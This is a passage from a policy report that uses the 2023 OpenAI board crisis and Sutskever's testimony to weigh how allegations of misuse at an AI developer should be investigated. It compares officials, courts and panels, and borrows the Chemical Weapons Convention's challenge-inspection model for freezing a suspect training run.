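Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and director of OpenAI and its chief scientist, made the written complaint. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records his sworn testimony, given in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He then spoke to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who asked him for screenshots as evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other.

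The directors also had their own reasons for distrust. Fortune (2024) reports Toner's claim that Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that was more favorable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported removing Toner. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single decisive event.

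Most or all of the screenshots in the 52-page memo came from one person, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, so the memo was much closer to the one witness in the invented case than to the dozen. Some claims were third-hand. For example, Sutskever's account of why Altman had left an earlier job came from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and Sutskever didn't check it with that executive. He also didn't speak to several other people whose experiences the memo described, because, he said, it didn't occur to him. He told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

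The memo may still have been right. Murati later testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he was sometimes deceptive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman denies lying to the board. He testified that miscommunication and a breakdown in trust led to his firing (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

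### Five days in November

On 17 November 2023, the four directors voted unanimously to dismiss Altman. Their public statement said, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered the board's work (Fortune (2023)).

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning. He testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors afterwards, and called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned in protest. Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and hundreds said they would accept. Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence, became interim chief executive and tried to rehire Altman.

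Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He recalled that when executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the company's mission. Sutskever disagreed, signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and voted to reinstate him. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reports that he later called this a "Hail Mary". He gave the danger to the company as his reason and mentioned no new evidence about Altman.

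Most of the staff had never seen the memo. They had to weigh a one-line accusation against the likely collapse of their employer, and many hoped to sell shares in a sale planned for that winter. Their reaction is therefore weak evidence of whether the accusation was true. Altman agreed to return only if the old board left and a new one "would work with me". All the original directors except D'Angelo lost their seats, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*.

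### What the law firm concluded

Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had stated its reasons accurately and acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without telling key stakeholders or letting Altman respond.

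Before the review was finished, an outside lawyer, Simon Gaugush, said it felt "more like a showpiece" to restore confidence (Carlton Fields' *Simon Gaugush Quoted in Bloomberg Law*). The reviewers answered to a board that existed because Altman had insisted on replacing the old one. But Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. The larger problem is that the published summary doesn't state whether Altman lied. The jury in Musk's lawsuit didn't settle that either, because it rejected his claims in May 2026 as filed too late (Local News Matters).

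WilmerHale's criticisms of the process seem mostly right, though there was some reason not to warn Altman. Sutskever said he kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the board's discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Considering how quickly the directors lost their seats, his fear had some basis. But the directors could have told Microsoft an hour before the announcement and had a fuller explanation ready for the staff.

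### How resistance changes the threshold

The threshold formula can include the chance that a decision won't last. Suppose that dismissing the chief executive in the invented case would do 30 units of harm if he is innocent and avert 60 if he is guilty, so the threshold is 33%. If there is only a 25% chance that staff and investors will let the dismissal stand, it averts 15 units on average and the threshold rises to 67%. A guilty executive who returns with a friendlier board is also more dangerous. If his return would do another 10 units of harm, the dismissal averts only 7.5 units on average and the threshold rises to 80%.

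Better preparation can lower the threshold again. The board could line up a successor, brief the largest investor just before the announcement, and ask a respected outsider to read the evidence and vouch for it. If these steps raised the chance of success from 25% to 75%, the threshold would be about 41%.

A board can also choose steps that need few people's cooperation. To suspend a chief executive's access to the training systems, it has to convince perhaps two administrators. If it openly dismissed the executive, it would have to convince almost everyone, including people who can't see the evidence without learning who the engineer is.

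An allegation of a power grab might alarm employees more than a complaint about candour did, but they would be less able to stop one by quitting if AI systems already did most of their work.

### Everyone has an interest

Almost anyone with the knowledge or power to act on a misuse allegation also has a stake in the result. Directors may depend on the accused for their information and their seats. Altman sits on the board that oversees him. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he could fire himself, he eventually said that he had "no present intent of doing so". Directors can also be biased against the accused. In 2023, Toner was judging Altman while, by her account, he was trying to remove her from the board.

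Witnesses have interests as well. Sutskever still held a financial stake in OpenAI when he testified, and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. This makes his criticism of Altman a little more credible, because it went against his interest.

A competitor may gain from any stoppage. According to Sutskever, OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's leaders discussed a merger on the weekend after the dismissal, in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea and the other directors were more supportive, but practical obstacles soon ended the talks. He didn't know which side had approached the other first, and he had heard only speculation that Anthropic had contacted a director that month, so his testimony is no evidence that Anthropic had a part in the dismissal. But a board that is already negotiating with a competitor will find it hard to persuade staff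 that it acted only on the evidence.

Governments have the most dangerous conflicts of interest. A defence ministry that relies on a developer's models may not want to learn that the developer's leaders are plotting to misuse them. A ministry in a contract dispute with the developer may be too eager to believe the allegation. A California court found that US officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. If the chief executive is plotting with someone in government, that person could suppress the engineer's report.

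### Separating investigation from restriction

Disclosing these interests helps but doesn't remove them. A stronger protection is to have one body establish the facts and another decide whether to restrict the developer. An official who has already suspended a model will want the investigation to justify the suspension. An investigator without that power has less to defend and is less useful to a competitor or minister who wants the developer stopped.

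American aviation roughly separates investigation from the power to act. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but only the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. The European Union separates these roles less for AI, because the AI Office, which evaluates models, is part of the Commission, which can restrict them. Most proposals before the US Congress would likewise give the Commerce Department a large role in both evaluating and restricting models, although Trahan's bill would leave the testing to independent organisations.

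Separating investigation from restriction also has a drawback. Suppose any given body has a 10% chance of being controlled by somebody with an improper interest. If one body does both jobs, there is a 10% chance that it could be used to impose a baseless restriction. If two bodies have to agree, and control of one doesn't make control of the other more likely, that chance falls to 1%. But the chance that at least one of them is improperly controlled, and could block action on a true allegation, rises from 10% to 19%. The restricting body should therefore be able to order a new investigation if it distrusts the first, and the investigator should report to more than one authority.

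### How the Chemical Weapons Convention treats an accusation

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes an investigation easy to start and hard to block. Any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state, even one not declared as a chemical site. The request must describe the suspected breach and the information behind it, but the convention sets no threshold for how likely the breach must be.

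The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The inspection goes ahead unless the organisation's Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours. That takes three-quarters of the council's 41 member governments, or 31 votes, and the council must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

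The accused state can't refuse the inspection, but it can protect its secrets. It has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them inside the site, though they can watch the exits in the meantime. It may cover equipment and log off computers if it makes a reasonable effort to show its compliance in other ways. Afterwards the council considers whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. The council can censure an abusive accuser and may consider making it pay some of the costs.

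No state has ever used the procedure publicly, although the United States has accused Russia and Iran, among others, of breaking the convention. There are several likely reasons:

- The accuser might have to reveal how it got its information.
- The accused could move a small stock of chemicals before inspectors got in, and a clean result would then help it.
- It could also retaliate with a request of its own.
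- States have milder options. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the organisation for technical help in identifying the poison.

Each year without a challenge inspection probably also makes the first one look more hostile.

The voting rule would suit an independent review of an AI developer, since the threshold for a review was only about 5%. On a panel of nine, for example, one member could start a review on the engineer's behalf, and it would take seven votes to stop it. The access rules would suit it much less. A reviewer who finds the computers logged off has almost nothing to inspect, and 108 hours is long enough to delete a chat log, so the records would have to be secured before the 108 hours began.

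Routine visits might keep the right from going unused. The chemical weapons organisation regularly inspects declared industrial plants without accusing anybody. If reviewers visited every frontier developer several times a year and never said which visits followed a complaint, starting a visit over a complaint would be less dramatic, and a chief executive would find it harder to work out that somebody had reported him.

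### An official, a court or a panel

Three kinds of body could decide whether to freeze the suspect training run. The panel in this report has five standing members, and any three of them can order a freeze.

| Who decides | Speed | Errors | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single official | Hours | Depends on one person's judgement and advisers | One corrupt appointment is enough |
| Court | About a day for an emergency order, months for a final ruling | Good once both sides have argued, worse when the judge hears only one | Difficult, but somebody else has to bring the case |
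| Panel of five | About a day if members are on call | Fewer, if members think independently | Takes three members, unless one person appoints them all |

Suppose any one decision-maker would order a freeze on 20% of false allegations and 70% of true ones. If the panel's five members judge independently, at least three will agree to a freeze on about 6% of false allegations and 84% of true ones, so the panel makes fewer errors of both kinds than one person would. Requiring four votes would cut freezes on false allegations to under 1%, but the panel would then miss 47% of true ones. In practice the gain would be smaller, because all five members would be reading the same file, just as five people who had read only Sutskever's memo would all have been relying on Murati.

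The panel is also harder to capture than a single official. If each member has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three of the five are corrupt is about 0.9%. Under a four-vote rule, two corrupt members could block any freeze, and there is about an 8% chance of having at least two. All these figures hold only if different people choose the members. If one president appoints all five, the panel is hardly safer than a single official.

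A court is probably the most independent of the three, and Judge Lin corrected a technical mistake the Pentagon had made about Claude. But she heard both sides and took more than five months to reach a final ruling. A judge deciding a secret emergency application sees only what the applicant provides, which can contain serious errors, as the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page did. Courts therefore seem better suited to reviewing a freeze soon after it starts than to ordering one on the first night.

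### The case for one fast decision-maker

The argument for giving this power to a single executive official is quite strong. In *The Federalist* No. 70 (1788), Alexander Hamilton wrote that "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" come more easily to one person than to a group. He added that a group makes it harder to know whom to blame. Secrecy matters especially here, because each additional person who knows of the allegation could warn the developer's chief executive. Speed matters too, because a panel that takes days to meet would be too late if he can copy the model's weights within hours.

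A rough value for speed follows from the earlier figures for a one-week freeze of the suspect run, which were 2 units of harm if the allegation is false, 5 units averted if it is true, and a 45% probability that it is true after both reports. With the error rates above, an official who decides at once produces an average net benefit of about 1.36 units, and a panel that takes a day produces about 1.55. The panel loses its advantage if it takes longer than about 40 hours. If the chief executive were about to do something irreversible, the panel would lose its advantage within minutes.

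A sensible compromise is to let one official freeze the run for three days, after which the freeze ends unless the panel confirms it. A wrongful freeze would then do about 0.9 units of harm. As with the SEC's trading suspensions, the official should not be able to renew the freeze on the same evidence. Any panel member should have the same emergency power, in case the official is a friend of the accused. The power should cover only narrow, reversible steps such as a freeze. Withdrawing a public model should require the panel's prior approval unless the danger is confirmed and spreading.

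Panels can also fail by doing nothing. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, at most three of which can go to one party, and needs four votes for most decisions, so it often deadlocks. In 2025 it had too few members left to act. President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission that year, so fixed terms may not protect a panel from the president. Members of an AI panel would need deputies who take over automatically, and someone other than the president should appoint at least some of the members.

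If it worked, such a panel could help with the problem that defeated OpenAI's directors. The engineers who have to keep a run frozen may never see the evidence, because it would identify the colleague who made the report. They might still accept the decision if three people whom the company didn't choose, and who had no stake in a competitor, had read the evidence and signed the order.
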